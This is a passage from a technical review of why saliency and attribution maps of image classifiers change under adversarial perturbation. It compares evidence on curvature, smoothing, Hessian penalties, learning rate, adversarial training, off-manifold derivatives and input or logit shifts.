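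## Testing whether curvature is the cause

If curvature makes gradient maps unstable, lowering the curvature should make the same attack less effective. Researchers have tested this by computing the map from a smoother copy of the network and by training smoother networks. Both changes can also affect the length of the gradient, the model's accuracy and how concentrated the map is, so a steadier map alone doesn't establish that curvature was the cause.

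### Smoothing only the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues took images whose saliency maps an attack had changed and, without changing the classifier, recomputed each map with softplus units in place of the ReLUs. As they lowered the softplus sharpness $\beta$ toward 1, the map stopped resembling the attacker's target and returned to the original. This worked for all the attribution methods they considered, and increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

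The recovery alone is weak evidence, because the attacker tuned those images to an unsmoothed network, and a perturbation tuned to one function may fail on another. The researchers therefore also ran 100 targeted attacks directly on the smoothed maps, with $\beta = 0.8$. The attacked smoothed maps matched their targets less closely than attacked unsmoothed maps did, even though the attacks changed the photographs by about as much or more.

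The comparison for gradient maps gave smoothing an advantage, because the attack on the smoothed version ran for 500 steps instead of 1,500, at a quarter of the learning rate. For LRP, both attacks used the same settings, and smoothing still helped. The LRP result is therefore better evidence that smoothing works against an attacker who knows about it, although the curvature theorem doesn't cover LRP.

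SmoothGrad was about as hard to attack as the softplus version but took more computation, because it needs a forward and backward pass for every noisy copy of the image, while the softplus version needs only one. For a single ReLU unit, the two methods are nearly the same. Averaging the unit's gradient over noise from a logistic distribution, which is close in shape to a normal distribution, gives exactly the gradient of a softplus unit. For the maximum of two features at (1.00, 0.99), softplus with $\beta = 12.8$ gives the map (0.532, 0.468), close to SmoothGrad's (0.528, 0.472) with the matching $\sigma$ of 0.1.

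However, a very smooth copy computes a different function from the original network. At an input of zero, a ReLU outputs 0 and a softplus unit with $\beta = 0.8$ outputs 0.87, and these differences can build up from layer to layer. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50 with a smoother activation, its saliency maps hardly changed under attack, but its accuracy fell from 77 to 10 percent, which is chance level for ten classes. Dombrowski's method uses the copy only for the map, so the prediction still comes from the original network. But if the copy can no longer classify images, the stability of its maps is poor evidence about the original.

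Smoothing can also change how concentrated a map is, which affects some stability scores. Wang and colleagues tested Uniform Gradient, which averages the gradient over evenly distributed noise. Smoothing clearly helped on ImageNet, where the average cosine distance under the top-k attack was 0.14 for Uniform Gradient and 0.16 for SmoothGrad, compared with 0.31 for gradient times input. On CIFAR-10, Uniform Gradient got a top-k score of 0.98, compared with 0.17 for gradient times input, but rank correlation was 0.62 for both. By their formula, the 0.98 means that just 20 pixels held 98 percent of the attacked map's total, so it probably reflects a very concentrated map more than a stable one.

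### Training smoother networks

In their follow-up, Dombrowski and colleagues trained well over 100 versions of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the weight decay, the sharpness of the softplus units, and a penalty on the squared size of the Hessian. Computing a full Hessian would take one backward pass per input value, so they estimated its size by multiplying it by a random vector. One random vector per image gave an error of about 6 percent.

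The table shows how well a selection of the networks kept their gradient maps under Gaussian noise of about 6 brightness levels.

| Training | Weight norm | Hessian norm | Map correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 30.8 | – | 0.32 | 85.8% |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.005 | 4.8 | – | 0.62 | 86.1% |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 30.0 | 504 | 0.34 | 85.6% |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 27.8 | 59 | 0.61 | 85.6% |
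| Softplus, β = 10, Hessian penalty 10⁻⁷ | 24.7 | 57 | 0.60 | 85.7% |
| Softplus, β = 10, Hessian penalty 10⁻⁵ | 20.6 | 8.5 | 0.84 | 85.6% |
| Softplus, β = 10, weight decay 0.005 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 0.64 | 86.1% |
| Softplus, β = 10, Hessian penalty 10⁻² | 17.1 | 0.4 | 0.94 | 80.1% |

These results are good evidence that curvature matters. A softer activation and a light Hessian penalty are different changes, but both brought the Hessian norm down to just under 60 and raised the correlation to about 0.6. A stronger penalty raised the correlation to 0.84. Accuracy barely changed in any of these cases, so the steadier maps aren't due to a worse classifier. Only the strongest penalty in the table reduced accuracy much.

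The Hessian norm doesn't determine stability by itself. The network with weight decay and softplus units had nearly the same Hessian norm as the one with the $10^{-5}$ penalty (9.5 and 8.5), but its correlation was 0.64 instead of 0.84. The gradient's length likely explains the difference, since curvature depends on the size of the Hessian relative to that length. Dividing all of a network's logits by 10 makes the gradient and the Hessian ten times smaller, so the curvature and every normalized map stay the same. Weight decay shrinks the weights in every layer, so it probably shortened the gradient as well as reducing the Hessian. The Hessian penalty may have shortened the gradient too, but that can't account for the whole improvement, because correlation ignores the scale of a map. Measuring the gradient's length for each network would show how much of the drop in the Hessian norm was a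 real drop in curvature.

The other weakness is that all the input changes were random. To first order, Gaussian noise changes the gradient by an amount that depends on the Hessian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The penalty lowers this same norm, but an attacker can search for the worst direction. Suppose one Hessian has an eigenvalue of 10 in one direction and zero in the other 3,071, while another has an eigenvalue of 0.18 in all 3,072. Both have a Frobenius norm of about 10, so noise changes the two gradients by about the same amount on average. But the worst step of a given length changes the first gradient 55 times as much as the second.

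The Frobenius norm of the Hessian is also an upper limit on its largest eigenvalue, so a low enough norm does constrain an attacker near the original input. The experiments don't show how much protection the penalty gives against such an attacker. In another test, which set a few random pixels to black or white, the Hessian penalty and softer activations helped less. This is consistent with the Hessian describing curvature only near the input, since the test changes a few pixels by a large amount.

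The combined treatment also stabilized maps that the curvature theorem doesn't cover. With moderate weight decay, $\beta = 10$ and a Hessian penalty of $10^{-6}$, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for gradient maps, from 0.78 to 0.94 for guided backpropagation, and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP.

### A regularizer tested under attack

Wang and colleagues did use an optimized attack. They added a penalty called Smooth Surface Regularization to the training of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and attacked the retrained network directly with up to 16 brightness levels per pixel. These are the averages over their four budgets for the top-k attack on 500 images:

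| Attribution method | Cosine distance, normal training | Cosine distance, with penalty | Spearman correlation, normal training | Spearman correlation, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| SmoothGrad times input | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The maps became more stable by both scores, and the targeted attack by Dombrowski and colleagues gave a similar result. But it isn't clear that lower curvature was the reason. A ReLU network's logits have no second derivative inside a linear region, so the penalty uses the Hessian of the training loss instead:

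$$\tilde H = W\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

The columns of $W$ are the gradients of the logits, and $p$ holds the class probabilities. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is $p_1 p_2 \|w_1 - w_2\|^2$. Halving both logit gradients at fixed probabilities cuts this eigenvalue to a quarter, and raising the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts it to about a ninth. Neither change necessarily makes a logit's gradient turn more slowly. The eigenvalue also does not depend on how close the input is to a border between regions, where the gradient jumps. The penalty may still lower curvature indirectly, but it penalizes gradient length at least as much as curvature.

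Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison. The network trained with the penalty reached a training accuracy of 81.2 percent, but the results don't include the training accuracy of the normally trained network. Heavier penalties lowered training accuracy to as little as 62 percent. The most stable maps came from a different method, IG-NORM, which penalizes changes in integrated gradients during training. Its cosine distance for gradient times input was only 0.04, but the network's training accuracy was 49.5 percent. A network that has learned little may have stable maps because its output depends on the image in a simpler way.

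### Stability from a larger learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks with a larger learning rate and no added penalty. They used ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on small batches of data.

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each weight update and limits how sharp a minimum training can settle in. If the loss has curvature $h$ along some direction in weight space, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum along that direction by $1 - \eta h$. When $h$ is above $2/\eta$, the weights overshoot the minimum by more at each step and move away from it. A learning rate of 0.01 allows curvature up to 200, while a rate of 0.1 allows only up to 20.

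This argument is about the weights, but a saliency map depends on the input. Because weights multiply inputs, a network that tolerates small changes in its weights will often tolerate small changes in its input. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a larger learning rate should not increase the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. One condition is that a ratio involving the network's activations, weights and internal gradients doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. Without that condition, flatness in the weights need not imply flatness in the input.

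The experiment compared several kinds of training on Imagenette. Sensitivity here is the normalized distance between the gradient maps before and after the attack, so lower is better.

| Training | ResNet-50, sensitivity | ResNet-50, accuracy | ViT-B/16, sensitivity | ViT-B/16, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 77% | 0.11 | 67% |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 83% | 0.07 | 73% |
| Smoother activation | 0.10 | 75% | 0.07 | 63% |
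| Penalty on the input gradient | 0.11 | 84% | 0.08 | 74% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.30 | 79% | 0.10 | 66% |

On ResNet-50, the larger learning rate stabilized the maps as much as a smoother activation did, and it also raised accuracy by 6 percentage points. The accuracy gain makes it harder to tell whether curvature is the cause, because some of the normally trained network's instability may come from poor training in general.

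Mehrpanah and colleagues call their penalty on the input gradient explicit curvature regularization, but its formula penalizes the squared length of the gradient. The penalty worked almost as well as the large learning rate, but took about four times as much computation as normal training. Since the score ignores the length of the maps, shorter gradients alone can't have lowered it. The gradient's direction must have changed too, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the shorter length.

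The results for sharpness-aware minimization only partly fit the proposed mechanism. The method is designed to find weights in flat regions of the loss, so it should make the saliency maps more stable if flatness in the weights matters. It halved the maps' sensitivity on ResNet-50 but made no significant difference on the transformer. Perhaps it found a different kind of flatness, or the large learning rate works partly for another reason.

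### Why attention maps don't follow

The larger learning rate often did not stabilize maps built from softmax attention, and sometimes made them less stable. Softmax turns a layer's raw attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If two patches have scores of 0.1 and 0, their weights are 0.525 and 0.475, and a small input change that swaps the scores moves each weight by only 0.05. If the scores are 50 times larger, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and swapping the scores moves each weight by 0.99.

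Mehrpanah and colleagues measure how concentrated attention is by its entropy, which is highest when attention is spread evenly and falls as it concentrates on a few patches. They prove that the lower a layer's entropy can go, the further its attention weights can move. Larger learning rates tend to increase the magnitude of the matrices that produce the attention scores, which allows lower entropy. In the first attention layer of ViT-B/16, larger learning rates did produce more concentrated attention, which was more sensitive to attack. However, the theorem gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that a small input change can move the weights that far.

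As a check, they replaced softmax with a form of attention whose weights don't have to sum to 1. With this change, larger learning rates made the attention maps more stable as well, at least with the GELU activation. The effect depended heavily on the activation function, so normalization can't be the only obstacle to stable attention maps.

These results limit the curvature account because an attention map isn't a derivative of the model's output. The output's second derivatives determine how fast a gradient map changes, while the first derivatives of the attention weights determine how fast an attention map changes. Suppose a layer attends to only two patches, and both pass on the value 3. The layer outputs 3 whether the first patch gets 99 percent of the attention or 1 percent. The output is flat, so training has no curvature to remove, but a perturbation can still shift most of the attention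 from one patch to the other.

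## When the model is at fault

When the curvature experiments changed the network but kept the attribution method, most of the gradient maps became steadier. This fits a view that Ghorbani and colleagues take of their own attacks, that the method works correctly and the network is fragile. A gradient map measures how the logit responds to tiny changes at one particular input. An attacked image is a different input, and the logit can respond differently there, so the maps for the original and attacked images can both be right.

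For the maximum of two features, the gradient maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) each correctly describe the effect of tiny changes at their own input. The same holds for the gradient map of the attacked truck photograph. If a cloud pixel has a higher score than a truck pixel, a tiny change to the cloud pixel affects the "trailer truck" logit more.

"Fragile" here describes the network's derivatives, since its label for the photograph did not change. The argument also applies only to the gradient as a measure of how infinitesimal changes to the input affect the output. It can't justify LIME scores that differ between random seeds, and it leaves open whether a viewer wants to know about infinitesimal changes.

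### Keeping the method and changing the model

A tester can check whether the model is responsible by applying the same attribution method to a different model. For example, if the average of the two features replaces the maximum, the output is 0.995 at both inputs, close to the old 1.00, but the gradient map is now (0.5, 0.5) at both. Only the model changed, so the flip depended on the model. It also depended on the method, because the Shapley values of the original maximum hardly changed between the two inputs.

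With real networks, the usual replacement is a robust model, one whose predictions resist small adversarial changes to the input. Researchers have compared robust and ordinary models on how clear their saliency maps look and how much those maps change when the input is perturbed. Evidence that a model's maps look clear is easy to mistake for evidence that they are stable.

### Robust models have clearer maps

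Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, set out to explain why the maps of robust models show recognizable outlines of the object. They measured how closely the gradient map resembles the image itself, which they call alignment:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

For a linear classifier that labels $x$ by the sign of $z \cdot x$, alignment equals robustness. The shortest step that flips the label is perpendicular to the plane where $z \cdot x = 0$, and its length is $|z \cdot x| / \|z\|$. The gradient is $z$, so this length is also the alignment. The equality breaks if the classifier has a constant term or is nonlinear, as real networks are.

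Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven settings. They varied robustness by penalizing the gradient of the loss, not by adversarial training. On ImageNet, median alignment rose steadily with median robustness, while on MNIST it rose and then leveled off. Within a single MNIST network, images that were harder to attack also had better-aligned maps. On ImageNet, there was no visible relationship between how hard an individual image was to attack and how well aligned its map was.

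Alignment also can't detect an unstable map. If a model outputs the maximum of two features, alignment is 1.00 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), although the saliency map shifts entirely from the first feature to the second.

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) gives a different geometric explanation. The researchers argue that a good map should be perpendicular to the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. To approximate the nearest boundary point, they ran several adversarial attacks on the prediction and kept the successful result closest to the image. They measured the distance between the gradient at the image and the gradient at that point. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the distance was 8.48 for an ordinary model and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones.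 On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced it from 59.9 to 1.23.

These drops are hard to interpret because this distance measure depends on the gradients' length. Dividing all the logits of the ordinary ImageNet model by 20 would lower its distance from 8.48 to 0.42 without changing the pattern of any map. Robust training tends to shorten gradients, so some of the improvement may be only a change of scale.

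Their comparison with hand-drawn boxes around the objects avoids this problem. The share of the plain gradient's score inside the box was 0.47 for the ordinary model and 0.60 for the most closely aligned robust one. For integrated gradients, the share was 0.50 and 0.65, respectively. But a measure based on overlap in area hardly changed, and for the gradient it was 0.33 on both models.

Neither result shows that the maps resist attack. Wang and colleagues prove a theorem connecting stability with boundaries, but it assumes a stable map. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between inputs, then the gradient at the image differs from the gradient at the boundary by at most $\lambda$ times the distance to the boundary. Stable maps therefore match a nearby boundary, but a map that matches the boundary at one image may still change abruptly near that image.

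### Stability under random noise

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, using 1,000 test images per dataset that all the models classified correctly. When Gaussian noise left the predicted label unchanged, the adversarially trained models' saliency maps stayed more similar to the originals than the ordinary models' maps did, as measured by SSIM. But the adversarially trained models did worse on relative output stability in all six comparisons.

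| Dataset and map | Sparsity, ordinary → adversarial training | Relative output stability, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, gradient | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 |
| Fashion MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 → 0.83 | 7.26 → 9.19 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.61 → 0.71 | 4.25 → 4.48 |
| Imagenette, gradient | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 |
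| Imagenette, integrated gradients | 0.63 → 0.66 | 5.56 → 5.60 |

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* presents this as a trade-off, in which adversarial training makes maps sparser and steadier under noise, but explanations may fluctuate even when the logits barely move. The score may produce much of this result, because it divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, and adversarial training is meant to reduce changes in the output. Suppose noise changes an ordinary model's map by 0.4 and its logits by 0.5, for a score of 0.8. If the same noise changes a robust model's map by 0.1 and its logits by 0.1, the score rises to 1.0, although the map is four times as steady. Sparser maps also have more pixels near zero, which can inflate the score. The SSIM result is easier to trust for measuring how much the maps changed, but neither result comes from an attack on the map.

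The study also asked 65 graduate students to rate gradient maps on a five-point scale. Maps from ordinary models averaged 2.08 for giving enough information to understand the decision, and maps from adversarially trained models averaged 2.99. Trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08. The students saw maps of unattacked images, so they could judge how clear the maps were but not whether they stayed stable under attack.

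### Stability under attack

An optimized attack on the maps of robust models gives more direct evidence. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, attacked Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The attacker tried to make the map highlight a square without changing the label, and could change each pixel by 8 levels. Each attack took 500 steps, with settings tuned separately for each retrained network. Seven people's judgments of sample maps set the threshold for counting a map as close enough to the square.

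The first three rows of the table list standard forms of adversarial training, which use images altered to change the predicted label and don't take the saliency map into account. The methods in the other rows add a penalty for changes in the map and differ in the attack they train on.

| Training | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy when the label is attacked | Attacks that produce the square |
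|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | over 40% | 0% |
| TRADES | 79.8% | over 40% | 0% |
| MART | 74.6% | over 40% | 0% |
| PGD-AT with map penalty, trained on label attacks | 69.6% | 41.0% | 0.2% |
| PGD-AT with map penalty, trained on map attacks | 71.0% | 16.2% | 99.9% |
| TRADES with map penalty, trained on map attacks | 88.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% |

This is the best evidence here that a change in the model can protect its maps. The fifth row shows that the attack can produce the square, so the zeros don't simply reflect a weak search. For ordinary networks, a related attack that also changed the label produced the square 99.3 percent of the time. Untargeted attacks also had little effect on the maps from the three standard methods, changing them by a mean squared error of at most 0.023.

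The evidence covers only one small architecture, one dataset and one kind of map. Grad-CAM depends on a late layer of the network, so the result may not carry over to plain gradients. The attack rewarded higher confidence in the correct class and didn't hold the logits fixed. Adversarial training didn't give stable attributions for the BERT text classifier that Sinha and colleagues attacked.

Hahnemann and colleagues say the reason for the protection remains unclear. Training directly on map attacks failed completely as a defense in the fifth row. They found no satisfactory training settings for that combination, so the failure may be due to poor tuning.

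### What the training data leave undetermined

One possible reason for fragile maps is that ordinary training data barely constrain most of a network's derivatives. According to the manifold hypothesis, realistic images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Training fixes the model's outputs on this surface, and therefore how they change along it. But no examples fix the derivatives in off-manifold directions, which lead away from the surface.

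Suppose every realistic input to a two-feature model has equal features, so that the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the correct output is their common value $t$. Four different models fit these data perfectly:

| Model | Output at (t, t) | Gradient map | Largest output change for a step of length 0.01 from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | t | (1, 0) | 0.010 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | t | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.007 |
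| $100x_1 - 99x_2$ | t | (100, −99) | 1.41 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | t | (1, 0) or (0, 1), on either side of the line | 0.010 |

Wherever the gradient exists, its two entries add up to 1, because the output has to rise at the right rate along the line. The data don't determine the difference between the entries, and that difference ranks the features.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove a general version in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Under mild technical conditions, any smooth function on a $d$-dimensional surface inside a $D$-dimensional space has a smooth extension to the whole space whose derivatives in the other $D - d$ directions can be chosen freely. If CIFAR-10 images varied in 30 independent ways (an invented number), the data would leave the derivatives undetermined in 3,042 of the 3,072 directions.

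One example of flat data is a bank's records of applicants' income and tax paid, where tax is always 40 percent of income. No applicant's income rises while their tax stays the same, so a model that uses both features can give them very large weights of opposite sign without changing its output for any real applicant.

Anders and colleagues use the theorem to compare two models at the same input. An attack compares one model at two inputs, so the argument needs another step: the undetermined derivatives can also vary from one place on the surface to another. For the two-feature data, consider

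$$f(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2}\,\cos\big(50\pi(x_1 + x_2)\big)$$

The second term is zero whenever the features are equal, so this model also fits the data perfectly. But its gradient is (1, 0) at (0.50, 0.50) and (0, 1) at (0.51, 0.51). Both inputs are realistic and the outputs differ by only 0.01, yet all the saliency moves from the first feature to the second. More data on the line would not prevent this.

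The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. The starting weights, the architecture and the training procedure also affect the undetermined derivatives. If gradient descent fits a linear model to the two-feature data, every update changes both weights by the same amount, because the features are equal. Starting weights of (0.2, −0.2) therefore end at (0.7, 0.3), which keeps their initial difference of 0.4. Weight decay would shrink that difference. Real images also contain sensor noise in nearly every direction, so they probably constrain a model's off-manifold derivatives to some extent.

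Adversarial training adds examples away from the surface, which may be part of why it helps. It would heavily penalize the model $100x_1 - 99x_2$, whose output can change by 1.41 after a step of 0.01. It would penalize the maximum or the cosine model much less.

### Stable predictions with unstable maps

Those last two models show why robust predictions don't guarantee stable maps. The cosine model's output always lies between its two features, so if an attacker starts from a realistic input and changes each feature by at most 0.01, the output can change by at most 0.01. The same is true of the maximum, yet both models have gradient maps that can flip.

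Real networks can also have one kind of robustness without the other. For the network in the last row of the attack table, an attacker could change most of the labels but almost never produce the square. That network was less stable than the three standard ones against untargeted attacks, which changed its maps by an average of 0.040, so its protection depended partly on the kind of attack.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* also reports results from adding a block that blurs the network's early feature maps during adversarial training. On Fashion MNIST, accuracy under attack was nearly the same without the block (67.7 percent) as with it (66.8 percent). But the gradient map's relative output stability improved from 13.12 to 11.77, and its SSIM under noise also rose. Something other than more robust predictions must explain the improvement.

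### Adversarial training changes more than stability

A robust model and an ordinary one may also rely on different parts of the image. Wang and colleagues note a rival explanation for robust models' clearer maps, which is that these models ignore patterns whose meaning a tiny change can alter. For example, an ordinary network might recognize a dog by its fine fur texture and a robust one by its outline. The outline would give a clearer map, and perhaps one that is harder to change, even if both networks' gradients changed direction equally fast.

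On Imagenette, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 96.3 to 70.8 percent, which suggests that adversarially trained networks learn different things from normally trained ones. Testing only images that every model classifies correctly removes the errors from the comparison, but not the differences in how the models reach the right answer.

Retraining also changed the maps of unattacked images. For the three standard methods that Hahnemann and colleagues tested, it changed these maps by a mean squared error of 0.036 to 0.047, more than the untargeted attack could change them afterward. The retrained network's steadier map is therefore also a different explanation of the same photograph. Some of the curvature experiments compared networks with similar accuracy, which removes one of these differences. A stricter comparison would also match the networks' outputs on realistic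 images and vary only their off-manifold derivatives.

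## When the attribution method is at fault

The opposite test keeps the model fixed and varies the attribution method. For the maximum of two features, the gradient flips while the Shapley values barely move. Neither method is wrong, because they answer different questions:

| Question about the output | Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does it rise if one feature rises slightly? | Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
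| How far does it fall if one feature drops to zero? | Leave-one-out | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) |
| How should the features share credit for the rise from (0, 0)? | Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

Each row is correct for its own question, but someone who chose Shapley values because they are steadier could still be misled. The first feature has a score of 0.505 at (1.00, 0.99), but setting it to zero lowers the output by only 0.01. Someone who used the gradient to find out what the output is based on would ignore the second feature, which could produce an output of 0.99 by itself.

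Sarpong and Commey generalize this. A tester can learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods only to the extent that the methods share a reference, a path, a way of perturbing the input and a definition of an absent feature. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects differences in those choices.

Even different versions of the Shapley value give very different results, and some give credit to features the model never uses, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data. A version that replaces missing features with fixed reference values gives $x_2$ no credit. If SHAP instead fills in a missing $x_1$ with values that are plausible given $x_2$, the two features split the credit equally, because $x_2$ alone is then enough to determine the output.

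### Comparing methods on one network

Yeh and colleagues compared several methods on the same networks. The infidelity scores here are for removing square patches, and lower is better in every column.

| Attribution method | MNIST, max-sensitivity | MNIST, infidelity | CIFAR-10, max-sensitivity | CIFAR-10, infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.15 | 15.99 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 2.38 | 1.18 | 15.99 |
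| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 16.03 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.35 | 1.20 | 0.93 | 5.78 |
| Map built to minimize infidelity | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 2.27 |

KernelSHAP was steadier than the three gradient-based methods on both datasets, and its infidelity was lower. KernelSHAP samples at random, so some of its remaining sensitivity may be noise. The infidelity comparison favors it somewhat, because removing patches is closer to what SHAP measures than to what a gradient measures.

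The table used random input changes, so it doesn't show how the methods would rank under attack. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found the opposite ranking with an optimized search, but they may have counted sampling noise as instability. A fair comparison would attack each method separately with the same budget, instead of reusing images tuned to attack the gradient method.

### Shifting every input

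Some maps vary with things that have no effect on the prediction. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, show this by changing how the data encode brightness. They add the same vector $m$ to every input and build a second network that cancels the shift in its first layer. If a neuron in that layer has weights $w$ and bias $b$, its new bias is $b - w \cdot m$, so

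$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

Every later activation, the output and the gradient are therefore the same for both networks. A linear model with one white and one black pixel shows what happens to the maps:

| | Black is 0, white is 1 | Black is −1, white is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Input (white pixel, black pixel) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Weights and bias | (2, −1) and 0 | (2, −1) and 1 |
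| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

With gradient times input, all the attribution moves from the white pixel to the black one, although both columns represent the same picture and the same prediction.

Kindermans and colleagues ran this test on MNIST with a network that was 98.3 percent accurate under either encoding. The maps from the gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet (which uses learned patterns in place of the weights) stayed identical. The maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero reference changed. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

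With a black reference, the integrated gradients map stayed the same under the uniform shift but not under a checkered one. The reference was a uniform image at the lowest pixel value in the data, which no longer corresponds to the original black image after a checkered shift. If the tester adds the shift $m$ to the reference $x'$ as well as to the input $x$, the difference $(x + m) - (x' + m)$ equals $x - x'$, and the map stays the same for any shift.

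This suggests a specific problem with the zero reference rather than general unreliability in the method. In the second encoding, zero means white, so a zero reference compares the digit with a white image instead of a black one. Integrated gradients requires the user to choose a reference, but gradient times input has no such setting, so a user could easily miss that the encoding has changed the comparison.

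An attacker can also choose the shift $m$ to produce a particular map. To make gradient times input return the scores $s$ for one image, the attacker can solve $s_i = (x_i + m_i)\, \partial f / \partial x_i$ for $m_i$ wherever the gradient isn't zero. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the target map.

The comparison involves two networks with different biases, and the shift applies to the whole dataset, so this is not a prediction-preserving attack on an input. The shift can also be as large as the entire brightness range, as with the MNIST shift of −1. The original network, which lacks the new biases, could give the shifted digits different labels.

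### Shifting every logit

A similar problem affects the model's output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit:

$$\tilde z_i(x) = z_i(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla \tilde z_i(x) = \nabla z_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the input to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, but the gradient of each logit can become almost anything, depending on $g$. Srinivas and Fleuret distinguish this from attacks that use nearly identical images, because it changes the model.

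*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image classifier. After an alteration to the model that preserved its output probabilities, heatmaps computed from the logits tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the class, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two ordinary training runs could in principle produce a similar pair of models.

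The logit shift can also distort a stability test. If a two-class model has logits $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and 0, adding $g = 10(x_1 + x_2)$ to both changes the first logit's gradients at the usual two inputs from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (11, 10) and (10, 11). Scaled to sum to 1, the new gradients are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), so the map now looks stable even though the model classifies every input as before.

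A different $g$, such as $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\, x_1)$, has the opposite effect. Adding it to both logits changes each by at most 0.001, but its slope can go from +10 to −10 when $x_1$ moves by about 0.0003. An input attack could use this to change the logit's map. The probabilities don't depend on $g$, so the fault here clearly lies in explaining a single logit.

The gradient of the log-probability avoids the problem because $\nabla g$ cancels. But this gradient approaches zero when the model is very confident, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small disturbances can then dominate it. Taking the difference between two logits also removes $g$, and the gradient of that difference doesn't necessarily approach zero as confidence grows.

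Srinivas and Fleuret advise against logit gradients, but they also ask why these gradients usually look meaningful if they could be arbitrary. They hypothesize that a trained network's logits partly track how common an image is within its class. To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) with penalties that should strengthen this link or shrink the gradients. They then used each network's gradients to choose the least important pixels in each image, replaced those pixels with the image's mean value and measured an ordinary ResNet's accuracy on the altered images.

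Gradients from the penalized networks identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients. This is good evidence that a network's own gradient isn't always the best guide to which pixels matter little to its predictions. Replacing a pixel is a large change, though, so the result doesn't show that the gradient is inaccurate for tiny changes.

### Choosing neighbors by the model's output

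*Rethinking Robustness* (by Kiourti and colleagues) tries to measure the weaknesses of an attribution method separately from those of the network. It argues that two images that look alike to people may not be alike to the model, so a tester should choose neighbors partly by the model's output. An input $\tilde x$ counts as similar to $x$ if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

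where $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class. The score, output-similarity robustness, is the average Euclidean distance between the map for $x$ and the maps for similar inputs. Lower is better. Because it is an average, it can miss a rare input that changes the map completely.

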